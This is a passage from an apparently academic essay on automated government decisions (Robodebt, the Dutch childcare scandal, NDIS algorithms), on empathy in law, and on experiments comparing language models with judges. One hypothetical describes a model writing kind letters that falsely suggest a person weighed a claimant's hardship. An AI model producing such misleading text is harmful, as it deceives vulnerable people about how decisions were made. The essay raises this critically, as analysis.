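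Before Robodebt, officials checked discrepancies by asking employers for records. Under the scheme, claimants had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Tribunal members set debts aside on appeal for the same reason, but the department neither challenged those decisions in court nor changed its method. The royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. Langford, drawing on a UN report, counts half a million flawed notices worth US$0.85 billion.

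Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, point out that Australia has no federal human rights charter, so claimants had to rely on administrative law. That was enough, because the government conceded in 2019 that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. These claimants needed only an individual assessment of what they earned each fortnight, which a program with the right data could have made without any sense of hardship.

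Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake from 2013, with harsher consequences. According to Calo and Citron, its MiDAS system averaged a person's earnings over a quarter. If someone worked for only part of the quarter and truthfully reported no income for another week, the system treated the report as fraud. The agency expected automation to let it cut 400 of its 1,200 jobs, and it did not check the system's findings. It charged penalties of 400 per cent and seized wages and tax refunds. People later reviewed the fraud cases and reversed 64 per cent of them.

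### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials and judges themselves caused much of the harm to parents who received childcare benefit. The benefit covered part of working parents' childcare costs, and the parents had to pay the rest. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parents should pay the other €2,000, but they can prove they paid only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay the full €10,000 because they could not prove they paid the remaining €500. A proportionate rule might recognise the €11,500 of costs they can prove and still cover five-sixths of them. The family would then keep about €9,583 and repay about €417.

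Software played a part in the scandal, because the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. But officials asked parents for the documents, rejected what they sent and demanded the money back. They accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which excluded those parents from ordinary repayment plans. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice.

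For years, the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, held that the statute required parents to repay the full amount. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax authority could take account of what parents had paid and could reclaim less if full recovery would be disproportionate. The legislature had not changed the rule. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

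The judge who sentenced Reyes had no power to spare him, but the Dutch judges, on their own later reading of the statute, could have softened its effects all along. A human decision-maker with legal authority to consider hardship may therefore fail to use it. These parents had human decisions at every stage, often several, so a right to a human decision would not have protected them.

### Machine failure and human failure

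Langford thinks critics of automation too often compare a faulty machine with an ideal official, when bias, laziness and error also affect human decisions. He wants states to minimise danger whether it comes from a person or a machine. He also warns against collecting scandals without following them up. Ontario's welfare software became notorious for 1,132 eligibility errors affecting payments of US$101 million, but he had difficulty finding evidence of the same problem in later audit reports, so the province may have fixed it.

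The Dutch case supports him, and so do figures on disability funding in Australia, where staff could amend computer-generated draft plans before approving them. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reports that people brought 7,132 new tribunal cases against the National Disability Insurance Agency in the year to June 2025, and that the agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of these cases. This isn't the agency's overall error rate, since people with weak cases are less likely to appeal and the scheme has about 750,000 participants. Even so, it would be hard to present the existing human decisions as a safe standard for judging automation.

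The comparison is harder to make than Langford's essay suggests. Arkansas had figures for the hours people lost but apparently none for how often nurses had got the hours wrong. Scale also matters, since Robodebt repeated one mistake across the country until the government stopped it. People sometimes resist a bad rule. According to the leading opinion in *Woodson*, American juries had often refused to convict when a conviction meant a mandatory death sentence. A program would not have done that, although whether a defendant benefited depended on which jury he got.

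Langford describes the traditional human rights approach as allowing efficiency improvements only if they make no individual worse off. On that view, ten fewer errors elsewhere would not justify leaving one disabled woman without care. Applied strictly, however, the approach would also prevent an agency from retraining its staff, since somebody would probably do worse under the new practice. A better reading is that overall accuracy can justify choosing a system, but a person whom the system treats badly still needs a way to have her circumstances considered, and the agency cannot answer her by citing its overall accuracy.

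### Hardship rules and referral

Arkansas, Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority all used crude rules, and better ones are possible. The care allowance program could check whether the sister works nights, is ill or already looks after somebody else, and keep the 28 hours if so. The agency could also write to the woman before cutting her hours and ask whether anything else prevents her sister from helping. If she says something does, the program would keep paying for 28 hours until an official had reviewed the case. Suppose 10,000 claimants a year move in with a relative and 8 per cent raise such a problem. At half an hour each, the 800 cases would take 400 hours, roughly a quarter of one official's working year.

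Such a system would probably satisfy the law on most benefit decisions. The European Court allows general rules, and in *McDonald* it accepted a reduction in care after the authorities had weighed the woman's needs against those of others. An American court took a similar view of Idaho's software for home-care budgets, which Calo and Citron also discuss. The agency knew that the tool would leave up to 15 per cent of recipients without enough money, but it never checked how many had received too little. The judge found a violation of due process but let the agency keep the tool, telling it to test the tool regularly and provide a "robust appeals process".

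Much depends on what triggers a referral to a human. The Australian legislation that allows the NDIS to automate evaluative decisions requires the agency's chief executive to publish a decision tree. The Australian Department of Health explains that the outcome might always be "yes" in circumstances A to D and always "no" in E to H, with any other case going to a human. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to determine. The department gives the example of a cheap item of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

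This sends a case to an official when the program can't classify it. But the woman with the care allowance is easy to classify, because an adult relative does live at her address. Her case is unusual because of a fact the program never collected, so she would fall under one of the listed circumstances and receive the fixed outcome, as Reyes did because he had used a gun. To catch cases like hers, the claimant must be able to start the referral herself, or the agency must send every unfavourable outcome to an official. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, propose something close to the second option. They would generally forbid automating discretion unless it clearly benefits the person, as it would in the equipment example.

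They also criticise the power, held only by the chief executive, to replace a computer's decision with a better one. A person can ask the chief executive to use it but cannot insist, which makes her a "supplicant". The Human Rights Committee and the Privy Council made a similar objection to pardons, but NDIS participants keep any rights of review they would have had against a human decision.

A statutory discretion does not help if the software makes no allowance for it. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an Australian department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments, as Brennan and colleagues note. Parliament had let officials choose whether to cancel, but nobody had changed the system, so it kept cancelling payments automatically.

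The largest current test concerns the disability budgets themselves, which the agency plans to calculate from a standardised assessment based on a tool called I-CAN. At a staff briefing in November 2025, reported by Lyons, a director said the resulting budget is "not a recommendation". The official who approves it, called a delegate, may accept the assessment behind it or ask for a new one, but may not change the amount. Managers added that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence. On appeal, the tribunal could order another assessment but could no longer change the plan. The agency argued that the change would reduce human error and make plans more consistent. It denied that the system was automated, saying that trained assessors would interview each participant.

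The assessor does gather information about the individual. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes questions about twelve areas of life, a questionnaire on living arrangements and informal support, and 23 more detailed assessments for people who need them. Some of these rely on reports from health professionals, which goes further than the briefing had suggested. This is much more information than the care allowance program had. If the questionnaire records the sister's bad back and the formula gives it proper weight, the budget may well be fairer than one set by a hurried official.

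It is too early to say whether the formula will do that. The agency is still testing the process, the department has not yet published the details of the calculation, and the first participants will not move to the new plans until April 2027. The consultation paper calls the assessment method "independently validated", but Weisenberger (2026) reports in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that the funding algorithm has not yet been validated. Both could be right, because an assessment can reliably measure a person's needs even if the formula does not provide enough money to meet them.

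Parliament has meanwhile added some protection for hard cases. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists a new way for people who need continuous 24-hour care to have their funding raised after certain ministerial cuts. When deciding whether a support is reasonable and necessary, the agency must also consider the risk that refusing to fund it would harm family carers, a requirement that fits the sister's situation. Before recovering a debt, the agency must explain it and give the participant 28 days to respond, which could have helped the people Robodebt targeted.

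But under the process that staff heard about in 2025, a delegate could agree that an assessment was complete and correct, see that the budget was still too small for the person to live on safely, and have no authority to add an hour of care. That delegate would be in much the same position as the judge in Belize. Whether a delegate with more authority would notice the problem, and whether noticing it takes felt empathy, are separate questions.

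## Whether a decision-maker must be able to empathise

Aust's argument that human rights law relies on a human capacity for empathy could mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. Suppose an official notices that a disabled person's budget is too small to live on. She might feel a pang as she reads the file, picture a night without a carer, or compare the hours of care the budget funds with a medical report and see that they don't match. People might credit her with empathy in all three cases, though only the first involves sharing a feeling.

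### Four things that people call empathy

*Felt empathy* is sharing another person's feeling to some degree. Suppose an official takes a call from a claimant who is sobbing too hard to speak. He starts to share her distress, but he does not know what is wrong, and he just wants the call to end and has no wish to help her.

*Perspective-taking* is working out what another person feels or needs, without necessarily sharing it. Con artists are often good at this. One might work out that a widow is lonely and frightened of unpaid bills, then use this to empty her bank account.

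*Compassion* is concern about suffering and a wish to relieve it. A clerk might confirm two hundred cuts in an afternoon without picturing any of the households, then give a tenth of his salary to a disability charity because he wants disabled people to suffer less. His compassion is genuine, but it has no effect on the two hundred decisions.

*Recognition of suffering* means treating a person's suffering as a reason that bears on the decision, and showing the person that one has done so. Imagine a tribunal judge who finds claimants tiresome. He reads in a doctor's report that getting out of bed without help causes the woman with the care allowance severe pain. Pain counts under the regulations, so he restores four hours and gives her pain as the reason. He feels nothing, has no particular wish to help her, and does not have to work out what she needs because the doctor already has.

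These usually occur together, and one often leads to another. But a legal duty must specify which of them an official owes, and a court must be able to tell whether the official provided it.

### What legal rules require

The European Convention's duties to weigh hardship concern what authorities find out and take into account. When the European Court held that Adele Price's night in a police cell was degrading, it considered how the cold and the bed affected someone with her disabilities, not whether the officers had felt sorry for her.

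Some statutes require something like perspective-taking. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who makes a decision for someone who lacks capacity must consider that person's past and present wishes and feelings, as far as they can reasonably discover them. The Children Act 1989 requires a court to consider a child's "ascertainable wishes and feelings", which a judge can do by carefully reading a social worker's report. English law also allows the release of some prisoners on "compassionate grounds", but the phrase describes the reason for release, such as a terminal illness, and a minister can apply the law correctly without feeling compassion.

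*Kurt v. Turkey* (1998) comes closest to requiring an attitude. Koçeri Kurt's son disappeared after soldiers detained him in their village in 1993. She went to the prosecutor, who made no serious inquiry. The European Court found that the authorities' complacency in the face of her anguish violated her own right under Article 3, separately from what had happened to her son. A year later, in *Çakıcı v. Turkey*, it explained that such a violation depends on the authorities' "reactions and attitudes" when relatives come to them. Although "attitudes" suggests feeling, the prosecutor owed her recognition, which he could have given, whatever he felt, by investigating and telling her what he found. Sympathy without an investigation would not have been enough.

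It is hard to find a human rights rule that requires decision-makers to feel empathy. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, lists "lack of humanity" among the features of AI systems that existing human rights law cannot fully capture, and proposes new principles to address them. Someone who thinks officials must share people's feelings would also seem to need either a new rule or an argument that the existing rules make no sense without those feelings.

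### How fellow feeling helped to create the rights

The historian Lynn Hunt supplies material for such an argument in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007). She asks why rights that hardly anyone had claimed for all people came to seem self-evident within a few decades of the eighteenth century. She partly credits novels in letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), about a servant girl whose master pursues her, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). Readers wept over these characters, and Hunt thinks they learned from them that people of another class or sex had an inner life like their own. Attitudes to pain changed in the same period. When a court in Toulouse had the Protestant merchant Jean Calas tortured and broken on the wheel in 1762, Voltaire at first attacked the religious bigotry behind the verdict, and turned against judicial torture itself only a few years later.

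Hunt shows that the novels and the declarations of rights appeared close together and that readers described being deeply moved, but it is harder to show that the novels helped to cause the declarations. Many people who cried over *Pamela* continued to accept slavery, and Hunt acknowledges that empathy spread slowly and unevenly. The historian Samuel Moyn objects in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that human rights became a popular international cause only in the 1970s, so their eighteenth-century origins explain less than Hunt supposes.

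The American philosopher Richard Rorty made a related claim about persuasion in "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality", a 1993 lecture for Amnesty International. He argued that people come to care about strangers by hearing long, sad stories about them, for instance about a woman far from home whose mother would grieve for her. He thought philosophers had wasted their time looking for a feature, such as reason, that all human beings share and that proves they have rights. Serb fighters then torturing Muslims in Bosnia did not believe they were violating human rights, because they did not count their victims as fully human, and a proof that Muslims can reason would not have changed their minds. Rorty added that people need some security before they can listen to such stories, since frightened people have little sympathy to spare.

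If Hunt and Rorty are both right, they have explained how people came to accept rights and extend them to outsiders, but not how an official must apply them. Horror at children's injuries in cotton mills helped to produce the factory laws, but the inspector's job is to check that the machine has a guard, and he can do that properly even when he feels no horror. People write rules down partly so that protection will not depend on the mood of whoever applies them.

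Rorty's example does show that written rules may not be enough, since the Geneva Conventions already prohibited what the fighters were doing. If officials and voters stop seeing benefit claimants as people like themselves, claimants may soon lose even their written rights. This is a good reason to want empathy in the legislature that writes the allowance rules and among the people who run the agency, but a much weaker reason to insist on it each time somebody calculates the hours.

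Lynne Henderson, an American law professor, argued for empathy in the courtroom. Her article "Legality and Empathy" (1987) uses the word to cover feeling another's emotion, understanding their situation, and acting because of their distress. She contrasts US Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the justices considered what segregated schools did to the "hearts and minds" of black children. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the majority upheld a law against sodomy, treating the case as a dispute over whether the Constitution protected a sexual act and paying almost no attention to what the law meant in gay men's lives. Henderson thinks judges can use legal categories to avoid facing what they do to people. In her view, empathy helps judges notice facts they would otherwise have dismissed as irrelevant, though she does not claim that it dictates the result.

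Her point applies directly to the care allowance, whose software has no field for the sister's bad back. Someone who tried to imagine the sister lifting the woman out of the bath would probably think to ask about it. But the help comes from perspective-taking, and then from recognition once the answer arrives. A questionnaire could also produce the answer if somebody had thought of the question. In *Brown*, the justices used their imaginations but also cited psychologists' research on segregation. Henderson's argument therefore supports a duty to look for hardships that the rules missed, but it doesn't establish that whoever looks for them must share the feeling.

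### Reasons for keeping feelings out

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that sharing people's feelings often makes decisions worse, though he does not object to compassion guided by reasoning. He compares this felt empathy to a spotlight that shows one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

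This problem is common in public services. In Elaine McDonald's case, a night carer for her would have used money that the council also needed for other disabled people. An official who has visited one claimant at home may give her extra hours of care at the expense of a claimant he has never met. People also tend to empathise more with those who resemble them. Human rights law protects prisoners, unpopular minorities and people suspected of terrible crimes, and they would be poorly protected if this depended on an official's empathy.

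Batson's experiment isolates feeling less well than Bloom's argument requires, because participants who imagine what a child feels are also taking her perspective. A participant who had imagined what every child on the list felt might not have changed the order. But an official with thousands of claimants cannot do this for each of them, and if he does it only for the few he happens to meet, he will favour them.

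*Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) notes that judges' oaths require them to put aside their feelings towards the parties. Federal judges in the United States swear to do "equal right to the poor and to the rich". In 2009, President Obama said that he wanted a Supreme Court justice with empathy, but his nominee, Sonia Sotomayor, told senators at her hearing that judges apply law to facts, not feelings to facts.

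A judge can recognise suffering and remain impartial. If the law makes illness relevant to a sentence, she does not take a sick man's side by reducing his sentence for that reason, though she would if she reduced it because she liked him. The bored tribunal judge was also impartial. He gave the woman's pain the weight the regulations required, and his boredom would give her no ground of appeal. If his decision is lawful, software that gives her pain the same weight cannot be unlawful merely because it feels nothing.

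A defender of Aust might answer that the judge could have felt something, and that he understands the words "severe pain" only because he has been in pain himself. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied patients who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The patients rated the pain in written descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and they recognised pain in faces about as well. But they gave lower and more erratic ratings to video clips of injuries in which nobody winced or cried out. Experience of pain therefore seems to help where other clues are missing, though people can learn a good deal about pain without it. The patients knew other kinds of suffering, such as grief and fear, so the study doesn't show how well a system with no experience at all would do. Finding out would require testing how accurately such a system judges hardship from a file.

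### Coglianese's empathic state

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, accepts most of the case for automation but thinks something would be missing. He expects American administrative law to adapt without much trouble. An agency that fines a food company for storing perishables too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but no court expects it to explain how a thermometer works. He thinks agencies could defend well-tested algorithms in a similar way. Algorithms might also be fairer than the present system, in which some of the busiest judges in one Social Security office granted under 10 per cent of disability claims and others granted over 90 per cent.

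Coglianese argues that a state could meet all these standards and still be cold, which would matter most where its decisions seriously affect people's lives. He finds the same gap in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes something away. Courts weigh the interest at stake, the errors that more procedure would prevent, and the cost to the government. Accurate, cheap software does well on this test, which gives almost no weight to whether anyone listened. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. According to the dissent, the family then lost their home and furniture, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The majority held that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough.

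Coglianese suggests that courts define a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, because many human decisions lack empathy and a right to them would also preserve human errors and inconsistency. Where an important interest is at stake, a court could require the agency to supplement the automated process with a person who listens and helps. Automation might make staff available for this by freeing them from paperwork. He quotes an estimate that US federal employees spend 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, which is less than an hour a week.

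Under this proposal, the software could still set the care allowance at 17 hours, but somebody would ring the woman about it. She may get her hours back if the caller can record that her sister has a bad back and send the case for review. If he can only say he is sorry, she receives compassion without recognition, much like the Australian pensioners whose assessors met them but could not change the result. A court cannot order an official to feel anything, so a right to empathy would in practice be a right to somebody's time and attention. That right would be more useful if the official also had a duty to answer what the person said. Agencies may not spend their savings on contact with the public, and Michigan's unemployment agency expected to cut jobs instead.

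### A sympathetic general and an unsympathetic one

Experiments have compared how judges and language models respond to a party's character. The best known uses a war-crimes appeal from a study by Spamann and Klöhn, who found that the defendant's character influenced US federal judges and an earlier ruling did not. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether he could be guilty of aiding its crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. In the half of the files where the earlier ruling supported conviction, the judges upheld Vuković's conviction every time and Horvat's about 40 per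 cent of the time, although each figure comes from only a handful of judges.

By contrast, when Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, the students tended to follow the earlier ruling regardless of which general they had read about.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, running each of the four versions of the file 25 times. Where the earlier ruling supported conviction, the model upheld Horvat's conviction in all 25 runs and Vuković's in 24. Overall, it behaved much more like the students than the judges.

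Posner and Saran also tried to make the model more sympathetic. One prompt told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. In its opinions, the model then often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt, and the general's character still had no significant effect. His character did make a difference when they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. By their own description, however, the model was then more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic general, which is the reverse of what the human judges did. Posner and Saran nevertheless treat this result as a step towards the behaviour of human judges.

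Four of the 14 reruns produced a sympathy effect; 12 of the 14 used other models. In one of the four, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sympathetic general again did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, showed no effect. All four effects came from models that could read the complete file, whereas GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed subtle signs of the general's character. This seems doubtful, because by their own account those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

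Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, got a different result when they gave judges a more ordinary case. They asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim by a woman who had been badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. Her pain, disfigurement and other such losses came to $750,000, which she could recover in full under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped them at $250,000. The researchers varied which of the two friends was more appealing, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, and found no evidence that this affected the rulings. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same case to GPT-5, which chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, whereas the judges had done so 52 per cent of the time.

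When the judges departed from the expected answer, they tended to do so by not applying the Kansas cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, when the law as the experimenters understood it called for 46 per cent. Posner and Saran think that some judges, having read a gruesome description of Parker's injuries, found it unjust to cut her compensation by two-thirds, whether or not she was likeable. If so, they were responding to her suffering, whereas the judges in the war-crimes case had responded to a general's character. Some may have had legal grounds for not applying the cap, because one of the two tests in the experiment favoured whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and Posner and Saran doubt that this wording allows only one answer. GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 4 models similarly applied the cap less often than expected, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3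 Pro did not.

Posner and Saran hesitate to call the model the better judge because it decided like students, whom few people would want on the bench, and because a judge who bends a rule can prevent an injustice. Both arguments have some force, but the war-crimes result is a poor example of either. The general's remorse after the war had little or no bearing on whether he had aided the crimes during it, although Posner and Saran note that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the general's state of mind. If it was irrelevant, the students and GPT-4o were right to ignore it, and Vuković had reason to complain about the judges. Posner prefers human judges, but not because of their sympathy. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that in a close case he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about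 it".

A useful experiment for the care allowance would make hardship legally relevant. Researchers could write pairs of files that differ only in whether the sister can lift, under a rule that requires the decision-maker to consider whether her help is realistic, and then see whether officials and models change the hours. We cannot tell from the existing results whether a model that ignores a general's charm would handle this well, and several of the models tested have since been replaced.

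### Kind words and who wrote them

Recognition also involves showing the person that their suffering counted, and language models are good at writing messages that appear to do this. *The Kindness Machine* reports four experiments in which 556 participants read about other people's good and bad experiences and compared replies written by AI and by humans. They preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when some of the human authors were trained crisis responders. In one experiment, they preferred the AI replies even though they knew which ones came from AI. An official who answers distressed people all day gets tired, but Dariya Ovsyannikova, who led the research, points out in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* that AI doesn't.

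However, people value a reply less when they know a machine wrote it. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense if people accept that a machine can work out what they are going through but doubt that it cares. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, finds across the literature that AI tends to write more empathic text than people do, but that people rate text lower when they believe AI wrote it.

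These findings are compatible. In the Toronto experiment that disclosed authorship, participants compared different texts, and the AI's advantage in wording apparently outweighed any loss from the AI label. Rubin and his colleagues kept the source of the wording constant, so only the label could make a difference.

*The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies, led by Joshua Wenger, in which participants could choose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to them. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said these replies made them feel more heard. They may have misjudged what they would like, or wanted something the ratings did not measure, such as knowing that another person had spent time on them.

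A more basic limit of the ratings as evidence about legal decisions is that the people and models who wrote the replies were not deciding whether to grant or refuse anything, so the studies could not show whether anyone's suffering had affected an outcome. The raters in the Toronto experiments were also judging replies to other people's troubles. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* raises a similar concern about medical research and calls for studies of what happens to patients as well as of how empathic the replies sound.

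Suppose the agency has a language model write the letters that accompany its calculations. The woman's letter might acknowledge how worrying it must be to depend on her sister, and how exhausting for them both, before informing her that she will receive 17 hours. Raters would probably score it highly. But if the program had already deducted the eleven hours when the model wrote the letter, the kind sentences had no connection with the decision, and the letter gives her the false impression that somebody weighed her difficulties. A curt note restoring the 28 hours because a medical certificate shows that her sister cannot lift would score worse but recognise her situation much better.

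The agency can test which kind of letter it is sending by rerunning the case without the sister's bad back. If only the wording changes, the system sounds sympathetic about a fact that makes no difference to the result. If the hours change as they should under the rules and the letter gives the true reason, it is hard to see what more the duty to take account of suffering could require. The woman might still wish that a person had read about her sister's back. That wish is about who hears her, which the Supreme Court of Pakistan has connected with dignity, so a more accurate calculation would not satisfy it.

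## Dignity and the right to a human judge

Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, considers that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes a right to a human judge. On her account, states that joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already accepted this right when they accepted Article 14, on fair trial. She wrote as UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Her reading does not bind states, but it is the strongest official statement of the claim that human rights law presupposes human decision-makers.

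She asserts this more than she argues for it. She explains what independence and impartiality mean, citing the Human Rights Committee and UN principles, then adds the need for a human judge in a single sentence that cites no authority. When she returns to the point, she mostly reports what judges told her. They agreed that AI must never make the final decision. Some thought that family cases need human understanding. Others said that a criminal defendant's dignity is protected only if a human determines guilt, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions.

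Judges know what judging involves, but they are not neutral on whether they could be replaced. The point about family cases supports having human judges in some courts but not others, much as Vos suggested. The claim that AI cannot reason is hard to reconcile with Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, in which GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than federal judges. The point about dignity would hold however well the machine performed, but Satterthwaite does not develop it.

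She does quote the Supreme Court of Pakistan's March 2025 judgment on judges' use of AI. The Court welcomed AI as an aid to research and drafting, insisted that the decision must stay with the judge, and called for national guidelines. In the sentence she quotes, it traced the legitimacy of justice to people's belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Taken literally, this makes legitimacy depend on what the public believes about judges, which researchers can test.

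### Competent, independent and impartial

Article 14 entitles everyone to a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". None of these words expressly requires a human being. The Human Rights Committee describes a tribunal as a body, whatever its name, that is established by law and independent of the government and the legislature. A statute could set up a machine as such a body and give it the power to decide certain cases. Its competence, in the ordinary sense, would depend on how well it decided them.

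The requirement of independence is harder to apply to a machine. The Committee's guidance covers how states appoint, promote and dismiss judges, and judges' security in office until they retire. A machine has no career or family that anyone could threaten. But the guarantees exist to stop a government from changing how the courts decide. A government that dislikes the rulings of a thousand judges has to replace them one by one, publicly, while whoever controls a machine judge could change every ruling in the country overnight with a software update. Satterthwaite has related worries about private suppliers, who may keep the workings of their systems secret and leave courts unable to switch to another supplier.

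This is probably the best argument Article 14 offers for her reading, though it isn't conclusive. A legislature could give the judiciary sole control of the system and require a public procedure for every change. Having a human judge is not enough to secure independence either. She reports that AI tools in China monitor and evaluate human judges' decisions and give the judges an incentive to conform to the model's output.

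Judges must be free of bias and must also appear impartial to a reasonable observer. A machine judge would have no family ties to the parties, but it might learn a bias from old cases. Satterthwaite cites COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Human judges were using that tool in sentencing. Assessing a court's impartiality therefore requires examining how it treats people, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

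Some of the Covenant's wording suggests a human decision-maker. Under Article 9, the authorities must bring anyone arrested on a criminal charge before "a judge or other officer", and Article 14 lets a court exclude the public where this is strictly necessary "in the opinion of the court". British tax tribunals inferred a requirement of human thought from much the same two words, "officer" and "opinion". But nobody was considering alternatives to human decision-makers when the Covenant was drafted, so the wording is mainly historical evidence that its drafters pictured people in these roles.

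### A new right instead of an old one

Yuval Shany, a former chair of the Human Rights Committee, doubts that existing treaties can be read to include a general right to a human decision. In *How far can you go* (Shany, 2025), he asks how much new content a court may read into an old treaty, given its language, its drafters' intentions, and what the states that joined it can fairly expect. Freedom of expression extends easily to new media because the drafters chose wording that left room for them. No similar wording leaves room for new kinds of decision-maker, and the drafters cannot have meant to regulate people's dealings with AI.

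Lawyers who want to base the right on an existing treaty usually turn to privacy, which courts have already extended to air pollution and forced evictions. In the *SCHUFA* case about credit scores, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, connected automated scoring with the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection. The Court decided the case without mentioning the Charter. Shany thinks privacy is a poor fit because replacing an official with an algorithm does not by itself intrude further into someone's private life. He sees the real concerns as dignity, having a say in decisions about oneself, and fair and transparent treatment.

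He begins the article with two old rulings. In 1966 the International Court of Justice warned that rights do not exist merely because they seem desirable. But in 1932 its predecessor had held, in a case about women's night work, that a treaty's general words can cover situations nobody had thought of. The 1966 warning counts against reading a human judge into Article 14 just because we would like one there. The 1932 ruling doesn't help Satterthwaite much either, because if "tribunal" is wide enough to include a machine, the drafters' failure to imagine one is no reason to exclude it.

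The expectations of states may support her better. Italy's 2025 AI law allows courts to use AI as long as the judge remains responsible for the decision. If states consistently do the same, a lawyer could argue that they all understand a tribunal to require a human judge who is responsible for its decisions. Practice is not quite uniform. Satterthwaite notes that some states have begun or are considering automated decisions in high-volume cases, such as air passengers' complaints, though with a human judge supervising.

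Shany and Satterthwaite disagree less about courts than they seem to. In his white paper of November 2025, Shany accepts that due process guarantees may already require human involvement in legal proceedings. But he is concerned with important decisions generally, most of which never reach a court. Satterthwaite's right would help the woman with the care allowance only if she appealed to a tribunal, whereas the kind of right Shany wants could apply when the software cut her hours.

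In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) derives three criteria for new human rights from how lawmakers and campaigners justified earlier ones: moral claims and considerations, problem analysis, and broad political support. The moral claims must explain why everyone holds the right, why nobody can lose it and why states have corresponding duties. The problem analysis weighs the benefits and drawbacks of recognising the right. Shany acknowledges that these criteria are mostly descriptive. They help predict which rights governments will accept, but they don't establish which rights governments should accept.

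His evidence that recognition is spreading comes mainly from data-protection law, starting in France in the 1970s and including Article 22 of the GDPR. The instruments differ a good deal in what they offer.

| Instrument | What it gives people |
|---|---|
| French data-processing law, 1978 | A ban on relying solely on automated profiling for certain decisions about human conduct |
| African Union convention on cyber security and personal data, 2014 | A right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated evaluation of certain personal aspects |
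| Council of Europe Convention 108+, 2018 | A right to have one's views considered before an important automated decision |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | A right to an explanation, and to refuse a decision made only by automated means |
| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | A chance to opt out, where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix problems |

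In December 2023 Shany concluded from this spread that the right was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right. He admitted that lawmakers seldom claimed broad political support for it, but expected that to change. The list is less impressive once one reads the right-hand column, which shows that governments on several continents agree that people are owed something when a machine decides about them, but not on what. A machine that properly considered a person's views would apparently satisfy Convention 108+.

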